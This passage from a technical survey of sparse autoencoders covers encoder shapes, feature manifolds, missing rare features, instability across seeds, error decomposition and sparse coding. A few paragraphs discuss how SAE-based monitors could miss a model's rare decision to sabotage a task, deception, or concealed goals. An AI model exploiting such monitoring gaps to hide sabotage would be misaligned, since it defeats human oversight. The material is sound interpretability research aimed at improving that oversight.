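For a ReLU encoder, the permitted set S contains all vectors without negative entries. For TopK, S contains only those with at most k nonzero entries. JumpReLU combines ReLU with a step function, which is itself a projection onto vectors of zeros and ones. The permitted set determines the region of activation space where a latent can be active, and so the kind of concept it can match.

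| Encoder | Where one latent is active | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | Linearly separable from all others |
| TopK | In a union of pyramid-shaped regions | Separable by angle, all of the same dimension |
| SpaDE | Near a prototype | Separable by distance |

When the seven weekdays are arranged in a circle, a flat boundary can separate any one of them from the other six, so a single ReLU latent can isolate one day. A ReLU latent cannot isolate the middle of three clusters in a row, because any flat boundary that includes the middle cluster also includes at least one of the outer two. A TopK latent is active only when its pre-activation is among the k largest, which allows its active region to have a more flexible shape. But k is the same for every input, so a concept that varies in 2 dimensions gets as many active latents as one that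 varies in 60.

Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial clusters. In two dimensions, some latents in the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs perfectly identified a linearly separable cluster, but no latent's F1 score exceeded 0.5 on a cluster that was not linearly separable. TopK did somewhat poorly on both. Another dataset had five clusters, with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension, while the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs adjusted the number of active latents to the cluster.

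The researchers then designed an encoder, SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder), for data with both difficulties. Each latent has a prototype, a point Wᵢ in activation space, and the encoder computes

z = Sparsemax(−λd), with dᵢ = ‖x − Wᵢ‖²

Sparsemax finds the nearest vector whose entries are non-negative and add up to 1. This usually leaves only the latents with the closest prototypes active, and their number can vary from input to input. SpaDE identified both two-dimensional clusters perfectly and adapted to clusters of different dimensions. In a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, some of its latents matched parts of speech exactly, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. On an image model, its best latents matched a few of ten classes exactly, including French horns and gas pumps.

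These tests used concepts that exclude one another, such as noun and verb. SpaDE has a serious weakness on activations that combine many concepts, as those in a language model usually do. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained it on Llama-3.1-8B, and it explained only about 62% of the variance, against roughly 85% for the usual SAEs. They also proved that if an activation is the sum of points on two manifolds in perpendicular subspaces, prototypes that fit the sums well generally lie far from either manifold. Each prototype would stand for a combination such as "Tuesday and red". The coloured shapes in the previous section were combined in the same way, but here the cause is the encoder rather than the sparsity penalty.

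### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues assume that an activation is a sum of a few points, each from its own manifold. They distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent one of these manifolds:

- In *compact capture*, a small fixed group of latents spans the space that contains the manifold, and the same group is active all along it.
- In *shattering*, different latents cover different parts of the manifold, with almost no overlap.
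- In *dilution*, more latents are active than the space requires, and they overlap without forming any compact group.

The number of latents needed for compact capture depends on the dimension of the subspace the manifold spans. One angle is enough to locate a point on a circle, but the circle spans a plane, so capturing it takes two latents.

A small example shows why sparsity works against representing a circle with few latents. Suppose an SAE only has to reconstruct the weekday circle, and each day lies at distance 1 from the centre. Two latents along perpendicular axes can do this, with an offset of −1 on each axis to keep their values from going negative. For a day at angle θ, their values are 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ. The SAE can instead use seven latents, each pointing at one day.

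| | Two shared latents | Seven latents, one per day |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Active latents (L0) | 2 | 1 |
| Average sum of values (L1) | 2 | 1 |

Any sparsity penalty therefore favours the seven latents, provided the dictionary has room for them. An analyst can then easily tell which day it is, but can see that Monday is next to Tuesday only by comparing the directions of two latents.

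To see when each outcome occurs, Bhalla and colleagues built a dataset from 48 known manifolds, with six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, disks and line segments. Each data point was the sum of points from four manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and values of k from 3 to 25. For each manifold, they picked the few latents that best matched it and measured how much of its contribution those latents could reconstruct.

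Compact capture was best at a k of about 4. A smaller k shattered the manifolds, and a large k diluted them because many redundant latents were active at every point. The exact optimum is uncertain, since a separate measure, based on which latents are active together, gave the cleanest groups at a k of about 8 to 16. Whatever its value, the same k has to be used for every manifold in the data.

The researchers then trained five types of SAE (ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens and about 33,000 or 66,000 latents. They collected activations for concepts such as colours, temperatures, ages, days and years from prompts like "They are 40 years old." On average over the manifolds and SAE types, reconstruction kept improving as they allowed more latents, and levelled off only well beyond the number that the manifold's dimensions require.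 Dilution was therefore the usual outcome across SAE types designed to fix quite different problems.

In most of the SAEs, some latents for years respond to the last digit and are active every ten years, while others carry information about the decade. A year such as 1987 activates latents of both kinds. No single latent's activation increases steadily with time, so an analyst has to combine many latents to tell whether a date falls before 1950.

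In Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a model represents temperature along a curve. One latent, labeled "Cold weather and its effects", is active at one end, and a latent about extreme heat is active at the other. Both labels may be accurate, but readers can't tell from either one that the model has a temperature scale. If a model represented something like its confidence in a false statement on a similar curve, a monitor built on the latent at one end could miss everything in the middle.

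### Regrouping the latents

An analyst who knows which latents belong to a manifold can reassemble it. Bhalla and colleagues did this for days and colours, using three latents for each. They got the clearest picture by projecting the raw activations onto the space spanned by the three latents' directions. Finding the right group of latents is difficult without knowing the concept in advance.

Engels and colleagues had grouped latents with similar directions. This can fail in both compact capture and shattering. The latents that capture a plane may be perpendicular to one another, and latents for opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which latents are active together or avoid each other. They recorded each latent as sᵢ = +1 if active and −1 if not, and fitted a model from physics, the Ising model, to the resulting patterns:

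p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The term hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct dependence between latents i and j after accounting for the other latents. Without that adjustment, two latents could appear coupled just because a third is often active with both. Latents that jointly capture a manifold have positive couplings, while latents that shatter a manifold have negative couplings because only one of them is active at a time. Dilution produces a mixture of positive and negative couplings. The method groups latents with strong couplings of either sign.

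In a test on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature, the Ising couplings clearly separated the three concepts. So did a simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that another is. Similarity of direction and ordinary correlation did not. The test is small, and because the simpler measure also worked, it is unclear how much the Ising model adds.

When applied to a whole BatchTopK dictionary, the method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias without any labels. It also found a group the researchers had not been looking for, which tracks uncertainty in scientific writing (the degree of measurement error and imprecision). This property is recoverable but not explicit, in the terms of the first section. Someone searching the labels one at a time would have seen only fragments of it.

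The regrouping is unreliable because many latents respond to parts of several manifolds, which blurs the couplings. Bhalla and colleagues call the method a workaround until better dictionaries exist. In their steering experiments, they tested whether the manifolds for temperature, age, years, colours and days affect the model's output. They had chosen all five concepts beforehand.

### Do manifolds explain unstable dictionaries and weak steering?

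Bhalla and colleagues argue that manifolds explain two common complaints about SAEs. One is that different training runs on the same activations produce different latents. If many sets of latents can cover a curve equally well, different runs may learn different sets. The other is that adding a single latent's direction to an activation often changes the model's behaviour weakly or erratically. If the latent covers one patch of a curve, adding its direction may push the activation off the curve instead of along it.

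The evidence on instability supports part of this. When the researchers compared different types of SAE, the latents' directions matched poorly, but their activation patterns on inputs from one manifold matched well. The SAEs had divided the same shape in different ways. However, some match is inevitable between SAEs that reconstruct a shape well, and the researchers compared different designs, not repeated runs of one design.

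The character-count curve is a counterexample. Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes covered it with very similar latents, whose ranges gradually widened in each dictionary. They suspect that the start of the line anchors the latents. A smooth circle has no such point, so an SAE could rotate its set of latents without changing the loss. The explanation is therefore more plausible for smooth closed curves than for curves with ends or for a circle whose activations cluster at seven points.

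Steering from Wednesday to Thursday requires removing Wednesday's direction as well as adding Thursday's. On a circle of radius 1, adding Thursday's direction to Wednesday's activation gives a vector of length 1.8 that points midway between the two days. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations between the averages for neighbouring values, and the model's answers changed smoothly and predictably. This shows that steering along a manifold works at layer 19, but not how much worse steering with a single latent would be.

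The results of Gupta and colleagues also complicate the argument by showing that, at least for weekdays, staying on the curve matters less than the argument assumes. The regions where the model is insensitive to small changes extend like spokes from each weekday to well beyond the circle. An activation can therefore leave the circle and still affect the model much as an ordinary Thursday would, as long as it points in Thursday's direction. A large enough multiple of the Thursday latent might do this. Points on the fitted curve midway between two days were among those where the model was most sensitive.

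### Can one manifold use up the dictionary?

Dilution also raises a question of cost. If each additional latent improves the fit to a common curve a little, an SAE might spend much of its dictionary on that curve and never represent rarer features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when this would happen. They treat training as a choice of how many latents nᵢ to assign to each feature i, so as to minimise

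Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), with Σ nᵢ = N

Here pᵢ is how often feature i occurs, Lᵢ is the loss on it, and N is the size of the dictionary. If every feature were yes-or-no, each would need only one latent, and the SAE would learn the N most common ones.

Now suppose that the most common feature is a manifold on which n latents leave a loss of n^−β, and that the frequency of the i-th feature is proportional to i^−(1+α). One more latent on the manifold reduces the loss by about βn^−(1+β). Spending it on a new yes-or-no feature reduces the loss by an amount proportional to i^−(1+α). The two gains balance when i is proportional to

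n^((1+β)/(1+α))

If β is smaller than α, the exponent is below 1, so the number of features found grows more slowly than the number of latents. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because nearly all the other latents represented a single manifold.

Whether real SAEs use more and more latents to cover a manifold ever more finely depends on the manifold's shape. SAEs trained on points from a simple circle used dozens of latents, and those trained on some other shapes used thousands. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss stopped improving early and the SAEs did not cover the shape ever more finely. Michaud and colleagues leave the question open because they don't know the frequencies or shapes of the features in real models.

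The evidence from language models is mildly reassuring. The weekday activations that Engels and colleagues found vary in distance from the centre, so their overall shape is closer to a cone than a circle. Gurnee and colleagues found only ten latents for the character count in a dictionary of 10 million, though some of these split further by line width.

### Context that lasts longer than a token

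SAEs ignore the order of activations in a text, as well as the manifold structure that relates the values of one concept. Their training loss sums error and sparsity token by token, so shuffling the recorded activations would leave the total unchanged.

But much of a word's activation comes from the text before it. Gupta and colleagues took 16-token excerpts from web pages, each ending in a weekday. In the weekday plane, activations for the same day were scattered, typically lying 0.65 times the circle's radius from their average. The researchers then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23. Most of it had come from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together.

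Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that the usual SAE objective is generally mismatched to language model activations. The objective amounts to assuming that the concepts at one token are independent of those at earlier tokens, and that their statistics stay the same throughout a text. In the language models they examined, however, activations took up more dimensions as a text went on, and the correlations between them depended on context.

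Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a part that can be predicted from earlier tokens and a remainder that holds the new information. Only the remainder has to be sparse. The researchers tested the method on garden-path sentences, whose opening words lead readers to misread them at first (as in "The old man the boat"), and on stories that move from one event to the next. It recovered the correct structure of the sentences and the boundaries between events, while standard SAEs had clear difficulty with both.

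*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2026) keeps the SAE but adds a loss term to its training that encourages a set of high-level latents to have similar values on neighbouring tokens. Without any labels, these latents came to track meaning separately from syntax, and followed the content of a text more smoothly than ordinary latents did. Reconstruction was about as good as before.

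This could help with monitoring, because harmful intent or a concealed goal usually spans a whole passage. A latent that switches on and off with individual words is hard to use to detect either, unless the analyst pools its values over many tokens. But training for smoothness assumes that the relevant properties stay steady across neighbouring tokens. The character count changes at every token and resets at each line break, so latents trained this way would be poorly suited to it.

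## What a good reconstruction score can leave out: tests with known features

Researchers usually judge an SAE first by its *explained variance*, the share of the variation in the activations that its output reproduces:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0. A high score does not show that the dictionary contains the network's own features. Checking that requires a list of those features, which nobody has for a language model. But researchers can make up features, build activations from them, and see how many an SAE finds.

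### Recovering 3,200 known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a space of only 100 dimensions. Each activation was a sum

x = Σ bᵢcᵢfᵢ

where fᵢ is the direction of feature i, bᵢ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is not, and cᵢ is its strength. On average, 20 features were present at once. The researchers then trained four types of SAE with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data exactly. To score recovery, they compared each feature with the latent whose direction was most similar to it.

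In the first version of the test, every feature was equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features.

In the second version, some features were up to 20,000 times as common as others, which is closer to what researchers see in language models. Each of the four types now explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

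A wrong dictionary can score well because an SAE can use a different set of about 20 latents to reconstruct each activation. With 3,200 directions to choose from and only 100 numbers to match, many dictionaries will contain some combination that comes fairly close to the activation.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because, unlike BatchTopK, it keeps exactly 20 latents active on every input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK also did best on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark whose artificial features are correlated. A TopK SAE with k = 20 and a BatchTopK SAE with k = 100 both explained about 89% of the variance there, but the average similarity between true features and their closest latents was 0.64 for TopK and 0.49 for BatchTopK. But TopK showed no comparable advantage on real activations, so these results are not a good reason to prefer it.

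### Why rare features go missing

The SAE loss is an average over inputs. If a feature with strength c is present on a fraction p of them, and its direction is roughly perpendicular to the others, leaving it out adds about

p × c²

to the average squared error. In the second version of the test, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. With frequencies spread as they were, the most common tenth of the features accounts for about 63% of all feature occurrences, and the rarer half for less than 1%. An SAE can therefore miss the rarer half completely with almost no effect on its score.

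The dictionary had one latent for each feature, so its size does not explain why some features were missing. The remaining latents may have reduced the error more by capturing common features in finer detail, or common combinations of features as in the coloured shapes example, than they would have by representing the missing features.

Real models show similar gaps. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites two examples. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but an SAE with 34 million latents had features for only about 60% of them. In the other example, SAEs trained on general pretraining text lacked features for a chat model's refusals, while SAEs trained on chat data had them.

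This is a problem for anyone looking for dangerous behaviour that seldom occurs. Suppose about 60 equally strong features are active at each token, and one feature, active on one token in a million, marks the model's decision to sabotage a task. That feature accounts for about one part in 60 million of the variance. An SAE without it would have the same score to six decimal places, and the loss doesn't measure how much harm the sabotage would do. Strength can partly make up for rarity, because the error from missing a feature grows with the square of its strength. Missing a feature ten times as strong as the rest adds as much error as missing one of ordinary strength that is a hundred times as common.

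An analyst can also add examples of the rare behaviour to the SAE's training data, but, as with a probe, that requires knowing what to look for.

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive an exact solution for SAEs and find that they generally recover the true features fully only if those features are extremely sparse. Otherwise, some features shrink or vanish. Sparse features are thus easier to separate, but leaving out a feature that is much rarer than the others adds little to the reconstruction loss. Cui and colleagues propose reweighting the loss to favour reconstructing the underlying features over the mixed activations, and report that this makes the latents more interpretable.

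### Random dictionaries that score well

Since no list of true features exists for a language model, researchers rely on indirect tests there. Korznikov and colleagues checked these tests by giving them SAEs that could learn very little. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B in the normal way, and compared them with three restricted versions:

- With a *frozen decoder*, the latents' directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
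- With a *frozen encoder*, the directions that determine when each latent is active stay random, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.
- With a *soft-frozen decoder*, each latent's direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or higher.

The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160. Sparse probing measures how well the best single latent classifies texts by properties such as language or topic. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact without altering others, for example by making the model output Japan as the country Paris is in while still outputting French as the language spoken there.

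| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Automatic labels did not clearly separate the versions either. Predictions based on the labels were right 90% of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one. Some latents in the restricted SAEs had convincing labels, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

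So a good result on these tests is weak evidence that a dictionary contains the model's own features. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any topic by chance. Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new type of SAE also train the restricted versions and report how much better the new type does.

In 30 comparisons across two models and three layers, the fully trained SAEs were still significantly better than the random ones at explaining variance in all 30, at sparse probing in 21 and at causal editing in 20. The gap in sparse probing also widened when the classifier could use five latents instead of one.

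Nor are the restricted SAEs fully random, because each still learns a large part of its weights. The soft-frozen decoder has more freedom than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random feature direction has practically no chance of lying within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of any starting direction. But a latent does not have to match a feature that closely to be useful. If u is its starting direction and w is any perpendicular feature direction, the latent can move to

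0.8u + 0.6w

which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Latent 1085, the detector for "short", had a similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction and still carried the letter. When the researchers tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which reduces the reachable similarity to about 0.3, the causal editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and explained variance from 0.79 to 0.69. The soft-frozen SAEs may therefore have succeeded partly by learning real features imprecisely.

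### Different seeds, different latents

If SAEs found a network's true features, two training runs on the same data should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on one MLP of Pythia 160M. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed for the starting weights. They then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

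By this measure, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less. The least frequently active latents were the least likely to be shared, so rare properties are again the most affected.

Some of the unshared latents seem meaningful. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well, but the closest latent in the other SAE was unrelated. An analyst who had trained only the other SAE would not have found this latent.

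In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to measure how often each latent reappears across runs. About half of the latents in a given SAE had a close match in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% had one in at most 5%. More training helped only up to a point, with about 8% of the latents still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

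The unstable latents matter less individually than the stable ones. They are active less than half as often, and their labels more often describe word fragments or punctuation. Removing them hurt reconstruction and the model's predictions far less than removing stable latents, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones.

The unstable latents, though, lie mostly in a lower-dimensional subspace, and different runs find nearly the same one. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in an artificial dataset with 80 features in general positions and 20 squeezed into a single plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. As with a smooth circle, SAEs can divide a crowded plane in many equally good ways. The information can then be recovered from each dictionary, even though no latent in one corresponds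 to a latent in another. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this may not explain every unstable latent.

Better reconstruction does not guarantee more stable latents. In the same experiments, a ReLU SAE explained 83% of the variance and had almost no unstable latents, while a TopK SAE with a similar L0 explained 89% and had about 10%. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. A BatchTopK SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B with 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the large-data SAE, but only 2% of its latents closely matched a latent in that SAE, compared with 29% after training on 50 million tokens.

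Checking whether latents reappear across seeds can reveal problems that labels don't show. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, many latents still got high-scoring labels, but few of them reappeared. However, a latent can be reproducible and still wrong. If a "starts with S" latent that doesn't fire on "short" gives a lower loss than one that does, every run may learn the same flawed latent.

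SAEs of different sizes also learn different sets of features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether a large enough SAE would find a complete list of the smallest meaningful features. They first moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some could replace similar latents, but others improved the reconstruction when added, so the smaller SAE had been incomplete. They then trained another SAE, a *meta-SAE*, on the latents' directions. It often split a latent from a large SAE into several more general ones that resembled latents from a smaller SAE, which suggests that many latents in large SAEs are combinations. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the size that suits the task.

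Failing to find a suitable latent in one dictionary is therefore weak evidence in an audit that the model lacks the feature. Training several SAEs with different seeds and sizes would improve the chance of finding such a latent, but they may all miss the same rare features because they share the same kind of loss.

### What the reconstruction leaves over

An SAE's error can be studied too. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, took the error vector e = x − x̂ and fitted the matrix B that best predicts it from the activation x. This splits the error into a part that depends linearly on the activation and a remainder:

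e = Bx + (e − Bx)

A missing feature would show up in the first part. If the dictionary lacks a feature whose direction w has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others, its absence causes an error of (w·x)w on every input x, which is a linear function of x.

The researchers then compared SAEs of different widths on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, all with an L0 of about 60. The total error shrank as the dictionaries grew, but the remainder stayed about the same size. When they extended these trends to even wider dictionaries, the total levelled off above the remainder. This gave them three components:

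- *Absent features* are the part of the error that should disappear as the dictionary grows.
- *Linear error* is also predictable from the activation by a linear map, but should persist however wide the dictionary gets.
- *Nonlinear error* is the remainder, which no linear map predicts.

About half of the error was linearly predictable. This half consisted of absent features and linear error, and the rest was nonlinear error. The split was nearly even in an SAE with about 16,000 latents, but the predictable share ranged from 15% to 72% across all the models, layers and SAEs tested, and was smaller in wider SAEs. The division between absent features and linear error is the least certain part of this breakdown, because it depends on how SAEs wider than any in the study would behave.

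The SAEs' outputs were about 10% too short, but this can explain at most part of the linear error. If shrinkage were the only cause, the error would point in the same direction as the activation, and the predicted error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with it.

The nonlinear error seems to contain fewer undiscovered features than the rest of the error. When the researchers trained a new SAE on each part, the one trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest. Both parts affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear error is not just harmless noise.

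Engels and colleagues also found that large SAEs do badly on mostly the same tokens as small ones, so a larger SAE is a poor check on the inputs where a smaller one failed. If the SAE discards a property that lies in the linear half of the error, a linear probe on the raw activations can still detect it. Experiments on harmful intent, described in a later section, measure this kind of loss.

Training an SAE on a narrower domain reduces the part of its error that a linear map can predict. O'Neill and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope's general-purpose SAEs, and a linear map predicted less of their remaining error. This would be expected if the general SAEs had used their latents for more common features. The medical SAEs had latents for infectious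 mononucleosis and for the hair cells of the inner ear, while several Gemma Scope latents that were active on the same kind of text responded to words such as "often" or "get".

Part of the improvement may come from the format of the data, since about 94% of the examples were exam questions from a single collection. The medical SAEs also left some nonlinear error, so O'Neill and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that SAEs of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires. For safety work, the same approach could mean training an SAE only on conversations about a topic such as computer security, but this would help with rare properties only if the analyst had guessed the right domain.

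### One-pass encoders and per-input coding

So far, the dictionary has been the suspect, but the encoder can also fail. An SAE's encoder computes all the latents in one pass. The older method of *sparse coding* instead solves a new problem for every activation. It keeps the dictionary D fixed and searches for the values z that minimise

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

One common algorithm, FISTA, starts from zero and repeatedly adjusts z to reduce the error, then pushes small values to zero.

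A one-pass encoder cannot recover the features in this small example. Three features have directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and at most two are present at a time, with positive strengths. Every point in the plane then lies between two of the directions or on one of them, so its position determines which features are present and how strongly. Sparse coding can recover them, although its penalty slightly shrinks the strengths.

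Suppose an encoder computes the first latent as ReLU(w·x + b). Whenever feature 1 is present, the latent should equal feature 1's strength, regardless of the strength of the other feature present. This requires w·d₂ = 0 when the other feature is feature 2, and w·d₃ = 0 when it is feature 3. Since d₂ and d₃ are not parallel, the only vector in the plane perpendicular to both is w = 0, and then the latent cannot respond to feature 1.

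O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a general version of this result. Whenever there are more features than dimensions and two or more can be active together, a one-pass encoder falls short of the best possible solution, even where exact recovery is possible. They call this shortfall the *amortisation gap*. In their synthetic tests, sparse coding beat SAEs at inferring the true feature strengths by more than 10%. But on GPT-2, sparse coding's latents were no easier to interpret than an SAE's. Labels for the latents of an encoder with one extra hidden layer had a median score of 0.83, against about 0.6 for the other two methods. The researchers suspect that they tuned sparse coding poorly.

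On a larger model, Engels and colleagues replaced the encoders of Gemma Scope SAEs with a search for better feature activations on each input. This reduced the unexplained variance by only 3–5% and hardly changed the nonlinear error.

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (ICML 2026), Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues tried to find out which component was responsible. They generated artificial activations from known features and withheld certain combinations of features during training. For example, feature 1 might appear with feature 2, and feature 2 with feature 3, but features 1 and 3 would appear together only in the test. A classifier then had to decide whether feature 1 was above a threshold. A probe trained on such data can learn to rely partly on feature 2 and fail when feature 2 is missing.

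FISTA with the true dictionary reached about 97% accuracy on the new combinations, even with 10,000 features, so the activations still contained the necessary information. FISTA with an SAE's dictionary did little better than the SAE's own encoder, because many of the SAE's directions were wrong and no encoder can make up for that. More training data did not close the gap for SAEs.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues therefore propose learning the dictionary by sparse coding as well, alternating between finding z for each activation and improving D. With up to 500 features, this method was about 92% accurate on new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the raw activations. With more features, it also failed to learn the right directions, and was less accurate than the probe.

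Nonlinear methods could in principle have a large advantage. According to formulas that Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite, if 100 out of a million features are active at once, a nonlinear method needs roughly 920 dimensions to recover them, and a linear one needs roughly 20,000. Many language models have a few thousand. But these formulas leave out constant factors, and in the researchers' own experiments, recovery became reliable only at about twice the nonlinear estimate. By that standard, the test with 3,200 features needed about 200 dimensions but had only 100, so inferring feature strengths was hard, although TopK did learn the directions.

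Sparse coding has so far brought only small gains on real models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers for eight text datasets on activations from Gemma-2-2B. Average accuracy was 95.8% with sparse coding, 95.6% with the raw activations and 94.6% with a TopK SAE. Sparse coding beat the SAE on all eight datasets and the raw activations on six. But these tests used familiar kinds of text. No public natural-language benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts, so we don't yet know whether sparse coding would help a monitor recognise, for instance, a familiar form of deception in a new setting.

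## A network that squares a number: features of the activations and features of the computation

Even a perfect description of a layer's activations can mislead an analyst, because activations contain structure that the rest of the network never uses. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, raises this objection to every method that decomposes one layer's activations in isolation, whether into SAE latents, principal components or single neurons. It argues that such methods tend to find *features of the activations*, which help to explain the activations' statistics, while analysts usually want *features of the model*, which the network's computations use.

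Training data contain far more statistical relationships than a network of limited size can learn to use. Activations are transformations of the data, so many of the unused relationships remain in them. Suppose every input is a pair of numbers that lies on a complicated curve, and the network treats the two numbers as unrelated. The curve will still appear in the activations, and an analyst may mistake it for something the network has learned.

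When the network does use a structure, it may divide that structure differently than the dictionary does. For example, an SAE might cover a curve with 500 latents while later layers read only 100 directions, most coarser than the SAE's latents but a few much finer. The merged latents for coloured shapes are another such mismatch.

Computing a function also creates structure of its own. The post's example is a layer of ten ReLU units that together approximate x².

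### One direction out of ten

Simple weights are enough to build such a layer. Let x lie between −5 and 5. Five units compute ReLU(x − k) for k = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, and the other five compute ReLU(−x − k) for the same values of k. The output is a weighted sum of all ten, with weight 1 for the two units where k = 0 and weight 2 for the rest. For x = 3, the first five units are 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0, the others are all 0, and the output is

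1·3 + 2·2 + 2·1 = 9

The network is exact at whole numbers and off by at most 0.25 between them. Its output depends on the ten activations only through their projection onto one direction,

w = (1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2)

Nothing in the activations marks this direction, because the same ten units can serve other functions if the output weights change:

| Output weights | Output for x = −3 | Output for x = 2 | Function |
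|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2) | 9 | 4 | x² |
| (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 3 | 2 | \|x\| |
| (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | −3 | 2 | x |

All three networks have identical hidden activations, so a method that is given only those activations must return the same dictionary for all three, although each network uses a different direction.

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which activations vary most, but these can be a poor guide to what determines the network's output. If x takes each whole number from −5 to 5 equally often, the first component explains 71% of the variance but is perpendicular to w. It mostly tracks x, including its sign, which squaring removes. Reconstructing the activations from this component alone would make the network output 10, the average of x², for every input. Reconstructing them from w alone would make every output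 correct, even though w explains only 18% of the variance.

The second component explains 25% of the variance and is fairly close to w, with a cosine similarity of 0.83. But an analyst who did not know the output weights would have no reason to prefer it to the first component. One commenter on the Apollo Research post pointed out that you can find w directly by analysing the gradient of the output with respect to the activations. In this network, the gradient is w for every input. The method works because it uses information about the later computation.

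### Many circuits in one layer

With a single output, one can read w off the output weights. The post therefore extends the example to a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 functions, using ten neurons for each, and writes the results to a 10,000-dimensional residual stream. Each neuron takes part in 20 functions on average. Each function has its own ten-dimensional subspace, in which perhaps one direction matters, and the subspaces overlap.

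An SAE trained on this layer would probably split each subspace into several directions, none of which is the important one. The latents might still look meaningful, because all the latents from one subspace would be active on the same subtask. The analyst would notice a problem only after finding that the latents interact with the next layer in a very complicated way.

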